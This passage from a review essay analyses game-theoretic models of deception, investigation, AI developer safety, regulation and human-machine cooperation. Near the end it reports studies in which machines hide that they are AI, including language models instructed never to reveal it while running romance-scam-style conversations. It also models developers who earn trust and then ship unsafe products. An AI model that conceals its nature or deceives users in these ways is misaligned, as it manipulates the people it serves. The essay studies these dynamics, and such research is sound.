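| Scale-free | 88.8%, with 2% fixed | 74.1%, with 1% fixed |
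| Fully connected | About 70%, with 30% fixed | About 80%, with 20% fixed |

Permanent truth-tellers give deceivers victims who never change strategy. They also make investigating a poor choice, because checking an honest partner wastes ε. In a fully connected population, deceivers earn more than investigators whenever truth-tellers exceed 30%, which is their share at the balance point. If fixed truth-tellers alone exceed that, investigators die out and everyone else ends up deceiving. Truth-telling earns more than deceiving whenever investigators exceed 20%, so a permanent 20% is about enough to end deception. The cycle also has 20% investigators on average, but their share rises and falls, and deceivers return when the investigators are gone.

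In the fully connected population, the reported peaks fall exactly at these two thresholds, but their heights are odd, given that Song and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of the agents who are free to change. Under the paper's payoffs, all of those agents should be deceivers just above the first threshold and truth-tellers just above the second, so both peaks should be 100%. Dividing by the whole population, including the 30% or 20% of agents who are fixed, gives the reported 70% and 80%.

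If the figures were calculated this way, the decline beyond the peak is partly arithmetic, because more fixed agents leave fewer others to count. The 85.1% on the lattice would then be about 98% of the agents who can change, and the 66.0% would be about 93%. This would remove much of the support for the paper's advice to calibrate the number of fixed agents instead of deploying as many as possible. The explanation fits the scale-free results less well, because the effect there peaks at 1 or 2%, declines and then rises again at about 30%.

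Comparisons between the networks also need care because agents copy according to their total payoff over all partners. An advantage of 0.01 per meeting adds up to 0.04 on the lattice, which gives a 60% chance of copying the better strategy, and to nearly 9 in the fully connected population, which makes copying it almost certain. Adding up payoffs in this way may explain some of the difference that Song and colleagues attribute to network structure. It also gives the best-connected agents in a scale-free network unusual influence, which may be why so few fixed agents are enough to shift that network.

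The contrast between the two kinds of fixed agent is better supported, since it appears on every network and follows from the payoffs. But once deception has ended, a fixed investigator in a population with 80% truth-tellers falls behind by an average of 0.2 per meeting, and it keeps checking only because its strategy can't change. An institution would need to keep paying for checks that find nothing. If deceiving were easier, it would also need many more investigators: 40% of the population at d = 0.3, and 80% at d = 0.1.

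### A penalty that works backwards

Song and colleagues also gave exposed deceivers a penalty, here called h, and tried values from 0.1 to 0.8. At d = 0.4 the cycle continued and moved closer to a mixture of deceivers and investigators, and truth-telling was no more secure than before. They concluded that exposure penalties alone do not remove the cycle.

The formula appears to undermine this test. A deceiver's payoff against an investigator is

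(ε − d)(1 − h)

When d is below ε, a deceiver gains even from meeting an investigator, and the penalty h reduces that gain as intended. But when d is above ε, the deceiver loses from the meeting, and a higher h, meant as a heavier penalty in the simulations, makes the loss smaller. At d = 0.4, a deceiver loses 0.15 to an investigator without the penalty and only 0.03 with h = 0.8. The investigator's reward for exposing the deceiver shrinks by the same amount.

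The next table compares the balance point under this formula with one in which the penalty increases the loss, so that 1 − h becomes 1 + h:

| Penalty h | Deceivers, published formula | Truth-tellers, published formula | Deceivers, penalty added | Truth-tellers, penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 20% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 8% | 40% | 44% |

Under the published formula, truth-tellers nearly vanish as h rises, leaving mostly deceivers and investigators. Song and colleagues observed this shift, so their simulations probably used the formula as published. If so, their results are not evidence that punishing deceivers fails. The experiments with fixed agents are unaffected, because h was zero in all of them.

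Part of the conclusion survives the correction. A penalty that investigators impose does nothing when a deceiver meets a truth-teller, so deceivers still beat truth-tellers and the cycle continues. It would just spend more of its time near honesty. If an exposed deceiver lost a fixed amount F to the investigator, the deceivers' share at the balance point would be

ε / (G + F)

Cutting the deceivers' share from 50% to 10% would take a fine of F = 2, four times the gain from a successful deception. A fixed fine also reduces deception where h cannot. At d = 0.1, any F above 0.15 lets investigators beat deceivers, and F = 0.4 cuts the deceivers' share from 100% to 28%.

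### Deceivers who are hard to catch

A fine applies only when a deceiver is caught, so it affects the most skilled deceivers least. In the earlier example based on Heller and Mohlin's model, level-3 deceivers give up 0.3 in payoff and succeed 60% of the time, while level-4 deceivers give up 0.8 and succeed 90% of the time. If each success gains 1 and there are no fines, level 3 does better. A fine of 0.75 for each failure removes level 3's net gain but leaves level 4 with a small one, because level 4 fails only 10% of the time. The fine must reach 1 to remove both. A fine that is slightly too small therefore selects for more skilled deceivers.

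Rewarding investigators instead could backfire. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) simulated senders who try to mislead and receivers who try to work out the truth, and found that the role with more at stake tends to lose in the long run. This suggests that a bounty for spotting lies could hurt receivers by raising their stakes, whereas a fine for lying should help them by raising the stakes for senders.

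Song and colleagues assume that investigation never fails. Suppose instead that a deceiver sometimes fools an investigator, and that the deceiver then gains the usual 0.5 while the investigator still loses 0.25. At d = 0.4, the deceiver ends up 0.35 ahead of the investigator when it succeeds and 0.15 behind when it is caught, so investigators must catch more than 70% of deceivers to do better than them. Judging by a speaker's manner would fall well short of that rate, so investigators would need records, tests or other evidence.

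Neither game includes false accusations. Interrogators and investigators question honest agents but never punish them. Sarkadi and colleagues warn of the danger of false accusations, citing Othello, who mistakes Desdemona's distress at his disbelief for a sign of guilt. An investigator that punished distress would give truth-tellers less reason to remain honest.

Deceivers can also choose lies that nobody can prove. Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, ran an experiment in which experts made announcements to investors, who could expose some lies afterwards but not others. When the experts had reputations to protect, they told fewer of the lies that investors could expose and just as many of the deniable ones. Fines that require proof, including penalties on AI developers, could have the same effect. The rate at which investigators catch deceivers would then fall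 as the fines rose, so a model with a constant rate would overstate the fines' effect.

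## Do AI developers stay safe when users check less?

Fines and investigators put pressure on AI developers, and users can add to it by checking a product and dropping it if it is unsafe. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir and colleagues modelled both kinds of pressure in one repeated game and asked whether developers would keep making safe products as users came to trust them.

### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

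Users and developers form separate populations, and individuals copy more successful members of their own population. A user meets the same developer for ten rounds and decides in each round whether to adopt its product. A developer makes either only safe products, which lowers its payoff by c, or only unsafe ones. Each time a user adopts an unsafe product, the developer's payoff falls by a penalty v, which represents fines and liability.

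There are five user strategies:

- Blind adopters use the product every time and never check it.
- Non-adopters never use it.
- Tit-for-tat users try it once, check every round, and use it again only if it was safe the last time.
- Trusting users are trust-based cooperators. They relax after three safe rounds in a row, then check a quarter of the time, and can come to trust a developer again after catching it.
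- Distrusting users play tit-for-tat until they have seen three unsafe rounds in a row. They then stay away and check a quarter of the time in case the product has become safe.

A safe product is worth 4 to the user, an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm, and the developer gains 4 from each adoption. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by c = 0.5. With a checking cost of ε = 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

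| User strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Safe developer | Unsafe developer, v = 0.1 | Unsafe developer, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adopter | 4 | −0.80 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Non-adopter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Trusting | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distrusting | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Users who check drop an unsafe product after one round, so its developer makes one sale instead of ten. Among these users, safe products earn a developer 3.5 a round, while unsafe products earn at most 0.4, even with no penalty. Among blind adopters, unsafe products earn 3.9 a round when the penalty is 0.1 and 3.0 when it is 1, so the penalty determines whether they earn more than safe products.

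### How users' savings make unsafe products profitable

Suppose the penalty is 0.1, every user checks, and every developer is safe. A tit-for-tat user who stops checking gains 0.5 a round, and a trusting user gains 0.24. Blind adoption therefore spreads, since the other users' checks still keep developers safe and those who stop checking lose nothing.

Let x be the share of blind adopters, with everyone else checking, and b the developer's gain from an adoption. Unsafe products become more profitable than safe ones when

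x > [r(b − c) − (b − v)] / [(r − 1)(b − v)]

With r = 10 rounds and v = 0.1, the users who still check protect everyone until more than 89% of users have stopped checking. Past that threshold, developers earn more by switching to unsafe products, and the users who have stopped checking don't notice. Longer relationships barely raise the threshold, which approaches 90% as the number of rounds grows. Raising the penalty to 0.4 increases the threshold to 97%, and at 0.5 unsafe products no longer earn more than safe ones, even if every user adopts without checking.

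The same path appears in finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers with β = 0.1. When ε = 0.5 and developers are safe, one blind adopter takes over a population of trusting users with probability 0.026, compared with 0.01 under neutral drift. Once users adopt blindly, one unsafe developer takes over the developer population with probability 0.040 if the penalty is 0.1, but only 0.0003 if it is 1. Once products are unsafe, one non-adopter takes over the population of blind adopters with probability 0.077.

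It is much harder to return from a state where nobody adopts and every product is unsafe. A safe developer there loses 0.5 a round and gains nothing in return. A distrusting user who tries a product also loses, and this user's strategy takes over with probability 0.0050 if a check reduces the payoff by 0.1, 0.0014 if it reduces it by 0.5 and 0.0002 if it reduces it by 1. Users are therefore more likely to return to a market they have abandoned when checks reduce their payoff less.

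In their own finite-population simulations, Bashir and colleagues found that trusting and distrusting users were most common when the checking cost was below about 0.2. Adding these two strategies raised adoption at every checking cost they tried. Part of that rise could come from having a larger proportion of strategies that adopt at least once, which was two of the original three and four of the five in the larger set. Random copying alone would raise the share of users with such strategies from 67% to 80%.

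### Three stable outcomes and a cycle

Using the replicator equation, Bashir and colleagues identified three simple outcomes that can be stable:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and products are unsafe | Unsafe products harm users |
| Everyone adopts blindly, and products are unsafe | Unsafe products still benefit users, and v < c |
| Everyone adopts blindly, and products are safe | v > c |

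None of these conditions includes the checking cost, the users' trust threshold or their checking rate. In the only desirable outcome, no users check, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice that users should never fully trust AI systems.

The simulations of the replicator equation set the penalty at 0.1, well below the safety cost of 0.5, so the checking cost (ε) matters. They began with equal numbers of every strategy. At the lowest checking cost, distrusting users became the most common and all developers became safe. At ε = 0.5, the population cycled. Blind adopters were usually in the majority but periodically gave way to distrusting users as developers turned unsafe. At ε = 1, blind adoption spread first, developers exploited it, and the population ended with no adoption and unsafe products.

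The payoffs explain this pattern. Users and developers are both indifferent between their options at a mixture of blind and checking users:

| Checking cost ε | Users who check | Safe developers | Average user payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 93% | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 49% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 0.14 |

The population cycles around such a mixture without settling on it. The paper rules these mixtures out, but its argument holds only if unsafe products still benefit users. In these simulations unsafe products harm users, and the paper's formula then gives the 49% in the middle row.

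At ε = 1, the balance point is 20% safe developers. Blind adoption is better than no adoption only if more than a sixth of developers are safe, so a small drop from the balance point is enough to drive users away. At ε = 0.1, the population cycles through states where many more developers are safe. But unless checks are free, even that population can't stay completely safe while v is below c, because blind adopters always earn a little more than the users whose checks protect them.

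Raising the penalty v while it remains below c reduces the share of users who check but leaves the equilibrium share of safe developers unchanged. Going from v = 0 to v = 0.4 cuts the share of users who check from 14% to 3%, while safe developers stay at 49% if a check costs 0.5. Universal safety becomes stable only when v exceeds c. In Song and colleagues' game, raising the cost of deceiving also reduces the share of investigators without reducing the share of deceivers.

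The collapse at ε = 1 is also partly due to an odd feature of the payoffs. Tit-for-tat and trusting users drop an unsafe product after one round but keep checking it in the other nine, which lowers their payoff. Those checks are useless because developers in this model never change. If users stopped checking products they had dropped, the balance at ε = 1 would have 57% safe developers instead of 20%.

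### Agents who learn from their own experience

Bashir and colleagues then replaced copying with Q-learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. After using strategy a and earning π, an agent updates its estimate of that strategy's value:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[π − Q(a)]

The learning rate α sets how strongly the latest payoff counts. An agent normally picks the strategy with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random.

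With a learning rate of 0.05, random choices 1% of the time and again a penalty of only 0.1, developers stayed safe at higher checking costs than they did under copying. At a checking cost of ε = 1, many users adopted blindly, but enough trusting users remained to keep developers safe. At 1.5, more developers turned unsafe, and at 2, developers ended up making unsafe products that users didn't adopt.

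More experimentation made safety more robust. When agents chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at ε = 2. Faster learning made safety less robust. At a learning rate of 0.2, safety collapsed by ε = 1.5, and with almost no experimentation it collapsed at ε = 1. Bashir and colleagues conclude that a variety of user strategies protects safety. This is right within the model, but some of the protection is an artefact of random choice. Three of the five strategies check, so when agents choose at random 10% of the time, random choice alone keeps 6% of users checking, over half of the 11% needed. Real users who find checking tedious may try it less often.

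### Who imposes the penalty

In this game the penalty is a fixed number, and no one has to impose it. In an earlier model, from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a third population, regulators, is responsible for imposing penalties. Users trust a product or not, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or don't. The three meet only once, so trusting a product here means adopting it.

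Regulators receive a payoff of 4 whenever users adopt, for instance through a tax on sales. They receive this whether or not they enforce the rules, so enforcement only lowers their total payoff, and they stop enforcing however large the fine on developers. If unsafe products harm users, users then stop adopting too.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first rewarded regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle, because enforcement makes developers safe, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch and no reward. The second let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt only where enforcement is good. A regulator that enforces the rules then earns 4 minus its enforcement cost, and a lax one earns nothing. With a cost of 0.5, regulators enforced the rules, developers complied and users adopted. With a cost of 5, regulators would lose 1 by enforcing,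 so they stopped. Where unsafe products still had some value, conditional trust then reduced adoption, and users missed out on products that would have benefited them.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) likewise finds that regulators become inactive as regulation gets more expensive. These results matter for the condition v > c because enforcement has to continue even when every developer is safe. Users who judge regulators by their reputation could give them an incentive to keep enforcing, but these users also need information. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add commentators to provide that information, but commentators may also save effort by not investigating.

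### Language models and people in the same roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the users, developers and regulators. In single games, letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o more trusting and compliant, even when regulation was expensive. It had the reverse effect on Mistral Large, which refused to adopt AI as a user and defected as a developer and regulator, even when regulation was cheap. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o became less cooperative as a developer and regulator after a cooperative start, while Mistral Large's cooperation fell and then recovered.

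We can't tell whether conditional trust works from two models that respond in opposite ways to the same payoffs. Both models are old, but newer ones differ just as much. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play competing AI developers in a race where unsafe development was faster but riskier. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

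Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move isn't evidence that a model has weighed the payoffs. Simulations like this are more useful for suggesting possibilities than for predicting what companies will do.

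The human figures come from an experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of participants raced for a prize, and each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, contrary to the experimenters' main prediction.

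In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had just made one, with the other measured factors held constant. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The 2026 model leaves out both effects, because its developers face no rival in a match and never change their conduct during it. A penalty that is large enough in the model may therefore be too small for a company that fears losing a race. However, the participants were not running AI companies, and they risked a private setback instead of a fine.

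### Does safety need both penalties and cheap checks?

Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI requires penalties above the cost of safety and checks that users can afford. Their stability conditions support only the first requirement. If the penalty, v, exceeds the cost of safety, c, and applies to every unsafe product, safety remains stable even when no users check.

Checks that take little effort can still help a population reach safe development and user trust. With v = 1, when adopters don't check, a safe developer does better than an unsafe one only if over half of users adopt. If all adopters check, 14% adoption is enough, because they quickly abandon unsafe products. Checks therefore help trust to start, and the penalty then deters developers from becoming unsafe.

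That division depends on the generous assumption that every sale of an unsafe product is penalised. The paper describes the penalty v as a consequence of getting caught, but its payoffs deduct v even from sales to users who never check. If inspectors working independently of users catch one unsafe sale in ten, the average penalty exceeds 0.5 only if the fine exceeds 5, which is more than the 4 a developer gains from the sale.

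The problem is worse if enforcement relies on users to report what they find. An unsafe developer among blind adopters then pays no fine and earns 4, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. No fine can keep developers safe if every user adopts blindly, and even with a fine of 10, unsafe development is more profitable once 89% of users stop checking. Cheap checks and penalties are both necessary in this case. Many platforms may be close to this situation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies marketplaces whose operators see only noisy, biased complaints and never learn the truth about a sale.

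### Developers who win trust and then betray it

No developer in this game behaves like the trust-based defectors in Perret and colleagues' version, who cooperate until their partner relaxes. To work out what such a developer would earn, suppose it makes safe products for three rounds and unsafe ones afterwards, with a penalty of 0.1.

A developer that betrays its users' trust earns 3.78 a round from blind adopters. A trusting user who checks a quarter of the time uses about 3.5 unsafe products before dropping the developer, so it earns 2.40 from trusting users, six times what an openly unsafe developer gets. If everyone who isn't a blind adopter is a trusting user, betrayal earns more than safety once 80% of users are blind, down from 89%. To prevent this, about a fifth of users would have to keep checking, nearly twice as many as before. The developer could earn even more by behaving well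 after it is exposed, because trust in this model recovers.

Even constant checking doesn't deter a developer from making nine safe products and then an unsafe one. With this strategy it averages 3.54 from every kind of adopter, slightly more than the 3.5 it would earn by staying safe. The strategy works because every match lasts exactly ten rounds, and ending matches at random would largely prevent it.

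Neither trick benefits a developer if a penalty above 0.5 applies to every unsafe sale, because each such sale then earns less than a safe one. The omission therefore has little effect on the result for v > c. It makes the results at v = 0.1 look better than they should, including the complete safety at low checking costs and the resilience of the Q-learning populations. It would also make any system whose penalties depend on complaints look better than it should, since a developer could wait until users had stopped checking.

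### What a calibrated test would measure

The model's thresholds are hard to apply without measurements of how often users check and what checking costs them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting AI agents run with little active monitoring. This is far below 89%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who doesn't watch an agent work may still inspect the result. Ordinary consumers may also check less than software practitioners do.

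The number of checks users make also doesn't show how effective their oversight is. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, and that no single behaviour reliably showed whether the oversight was effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that users treat fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Checking for these signs takes little effort but catches few errors. To test whether oversight works, researchers would need to plant known faults and record how many users find them.

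Developers may also improve only what others check. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI providers respond to published test scores. Keeping the test questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The measure of safety should therefore cover qualities that neither users nor official tests examine.

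*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) presents a method for measuring trust. Teams of language-model agents had to combine answers to several puzzles, and an agent could spend a coin to verify a teammate's work. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, to separate trust in a particular partner from general caution. With a reliable partner, four of the six models checked about 60 to 85% less than their memoryless versions. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and averaged 2.5 when the partner failed twice after three reliable games. These results come from only five to ten runs per condition. The method would also work with people.

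A fuller experiment would let participants playing developers change their product's hidden quality in any round, and would end matches at random. The experimenters would vary the price of a check and the size of the penalty, and apply the penalty either to every unsafe product or only after a user complains. If the model is right, a large automatic penalty should keep quality high even as users stop checking. If the penalty depends on complaints, quality should fall once enough users check less. Comparing the quality of each developer's product just before and just after its user starts checking less would show whether developers wait until users trust them before lowering quality.

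## How people treat a machine whose actions they cannot see

The users in these models adopt or drop a product based on what they gain from it. Real people also respond to what they think their partner is, and may treat the same behaviour differently when it comes from a machine. A company that deploys a bot can therefore hide what the bot is as well as what it does. Far more of the evidence is about hiding what the bot is.

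### Bots that pass as human

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. The experimenters correctly told about half of each group whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite. The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional lapse and punishes prolonged defection.

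Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. Cooperation between humans declined during the match, while the bot kept its partners' cooperation steady. But participants cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Revealing the bot's identity lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. Hiding its identity raised cooperation because the bot played a good strategy and people treated it as generously as they treat each other.

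The bias was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* that people kept their prejudice no matter what the algorithm did. The regressions show that they also responded to its behaviour. In round 2, believing the partner was human had about half as much effect as the partner's cooperation in round 1 (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.98).

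Part of the ten-point loss may come from how the bot learns from its partner's defections. S++ starts with its expected payoff set to that of mutual cooperation and lowers it when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation again. The expected payoff fell further when people knew S++ was a bot.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 people who knew they were playing a bot that they would be better off treating it as a human. The advice made no difference, although participants who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more.

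### Exploitation without distrust

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to cheat, or because they expect it to cooperate and are willing to exploit it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021) separated these explanations by asking participants to predict their partner's choice. Each participant played a single game with either a person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people did in the same role.

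In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the outcome to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Their prisoner's dilemma is the donation game with b = 70 and c = 30, plus 30 points for each player. Chicken has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift game. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, to compare them with the original American participants. The table shows how often people cooperated:

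| Game | With a human, 2021 study | With an AI, 2021 study | With a human, Japan | With an AI, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | | |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | | |

The second player in the trust game already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust cannot explain the drop in cooperation from 75% to 34%. Of the participants who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. The difference was small and not significant in the stag hunt, where a player who defects against a cooperator lowers their own payoff. Participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting machines.

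If machines also changed their strategies to earn more, this exploitation would make them less willing to trust people. The first player can end the game at once for a safe 30 points, or trust the second player and earn either 70 or nothing. Trusting therefore earns more on average only if the second player cooperates more than 43% of the time. At the cooperation rates in the 2021 study, a trusting human earns about 53 points on average and a trusting AI about 24. The AI would do better by ending the game at once, but both players would then earn less than if they had cooperated.

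At the Japanese rate of 56%, a trusting AI earns 39 points, so trust is still worthwhile. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Among Japanese second players in the trust game and people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with AI agents. That difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate tendency to exploit AI. There is firmer evidence that people exploit AI less in Japan than in the United States.

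Cheating a program may hurt nobody, so the way people treat one might not show how they treat a machine that acts for someone else. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) therefore had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the payoffs. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for the other participant, and 56% when that participant decided. In the trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a person.

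Participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues also rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, so distrust probably played a part. Their cooperation in the stag hunt fell from 76% with a human partner to 70% with the AI. Karpus and colleagues observed the same six-point drop among 205 people but could not distinguish it from chance. However, Dvorak and colleagues had each participant make one choice for a human partner and another for the AI, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

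Cooperation did not fall when participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made a decision, although they expected many others to delegate to ChatGPT. Participants delegated their own decisions to ChatGPT in 41% of cases when their partners would not find out, and in 38% when they would.

### When people can talk to the machine

Chatting with a machine can make people much more likely to cooperate with it, even when they know it is a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another participant. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.8. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before each match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%.

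People who chatted every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. This gap was borderline statistically significant and could not be distinguished from zero in the last three matches. The experiment had no pairs of people playing without chat, so it cannot show whether chat removed a bias against the AI or there was none to begin with. GPT-5.2 also cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten matches and rarely defected first, so participants were responding to its cooperation as well as its messages.

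With chat every round, an estimated 40% of participants cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% of those playing a human. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat. A deceiver needs partners who cooperate unconditionally, but these estimates may overstate how many do, because when a partner almost never defects, a player who would retaliate looks the same as one who would not.

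Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time. An AI that started cheating might therefore face less retaliation than people had threatened.

Other experiments suggest that keeping promises matters, though a machine may not have to keep every one. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner who proposed cooperation and kept the commitment, whether the partner was a human or an AI. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents in an experiment with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did, although they sometimes broke their promises. The cooperative agents drew less, which fits the evidence that people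 take advantage of benevolent machines.

### When people can learn what machines do

Good conduct builds trust in machines only if people can tell that machines are responsible for it. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game of choosing partners. A selector with 10 points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The gift tripled to 30 points, and the candidate decided how many to return. Selectors could question the candidates before choosing, and afterwards they saw what both had decided.

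Some candidates were bots running GPT-4o. In the first study, which did not reveal this, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as the humans'. Selectors still gave 53% of their investments to humans, which was no different from choosing at random.

Selectors attributed the bots' generosity to humans. By the last round, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but those candidates returned only 9.7, less than the selector would have had by keeping the money. Selectors also underestimated the bots by an average of 5.4 points. Stingy human candidates therefore benefited from the bots' generosity without having to deceive anyone.

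In the second study, some groups saw a label showing which candidates were bots. Selectors avoided the labelled bots at first, but came to prefer them as they saw how much the bots returned. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same two effects of disclosure in three experiments with 975 people.

By contrast, the people who knew they were playing a bot in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment remained less cooperative throughout 50 rounds. The different opportunities for exploitation in the two games may explain this. A selector cannot exploit a generous candidate, so learning that bots are generous is a reason to choose them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that a bot is cooperative may see a chance to take advantage of it, so experience can correct people's distrust without making them less willing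 to exploit a machine.

The label also worked because all the bots used the same model and behaved similarly. The label let selectors learn about bots as a group, not about any particular bot. If some companies ran generous bots and others ran selfish ones, a selfish bot could benefit from the group's good reputation.

### When a machine gains by hiding what it is

These experiments end too soon to show what happens when people's behaviour towards machines changes how they treat each other. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models this with the ultimatum game. One player offers the other a share p of a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Each person has a usual offer and a minimum share they will accept, and people copy those who earn more. When they know nothing about each other's past decisions, they end up offering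 almost nothing and accepting offers that small.

Cimpeanu and Stewart then added machines designed to encourage fairness. The machines are more likely to accept higher offers, and they try to work out each person's minimum and offer exactly that. The population can end up fair to everyone, selfish to everyone, or fair only to machines. If γ is the share of a person's partners who are machines and f(p) is the chance that a machine accepts an offer p, the fair outcome satisfies

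(1 − p) f′(p) = f(p) + (1 − γ)/γ

where f′(p) is how steeply that chance rises with the offer. Someone who offers slightly more gives up money to every human partner, who would have accepted the lower offer anyway, and benefits only because machines refuse less often. If a tenth of partners are machines, and they accept an offer of 25% half the time, the fair outcome requires a sharp threshold. The machines must accept only about 7% of the time when a person offers 20%, but 93% of the time when the offer is 30%. If a fifth of partners are machines, the threshold can be less than half as steep.

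People who are fair only to machines refuse offers from each other. The machines give people whatever minimum they demand, so people gain by demanding more, and their minimums rise to half the sum. With the sharp threshold above, however, people offer only about a third, which machines accept but other people refuse. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that machines can avoid this outcome by refusing anything less than an equal split.

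The outcome may also be less stable than it appears, because the analysis considers only small changes in strategy. A person who jumped from offering a third to offering half would have every offer accepted and earn far more than the others, who could then copy that offer.

In all these cases people did not know which partners were machines. When Cimpeanu and Stewart let people learn this and change their behaviour in response, a machine always did best by disclosing its identity either every time or never. Disclosure can lower people's offers, but the model also allows for it to help the machine judge the smallest share they will accept. In one setting, people offer 40% and demand at least 40%, and disclosure eliminates a tenth of the cases in which the machine underestimates what they demand.

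Dvorak and colleagues found that participants offered ChatGPT about 6% less than they offered a person, and demanded about 1% more from it. With reactions of that size in this setting, disclosure benefits the machine only if it would otherwise judge people's minimums correctly less than about 41% of the time. A more accurate machine would do better by hiding. The 41% threshold depends on the assumed benefit from disclosure, which could be larger or smaller in practice.

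In the repeated donation game, disclosure usually made it harder to find a strategy that gave people a share they would accept. Cimpeanu and Stewart's machines conceal their nature to promote fairness, but a machine designed to exploit people could also benefit from concealment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested language models in conversations modelled on romance scams, instructing them never to reveal that they were AI. Participants trusted them more than the human partners and complied with their requests significantly more often. When the experimenters later revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified it. Few had realised during the conversations that they were talking to an AI, although some had briefly had doubts.

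### Whether people pay to check

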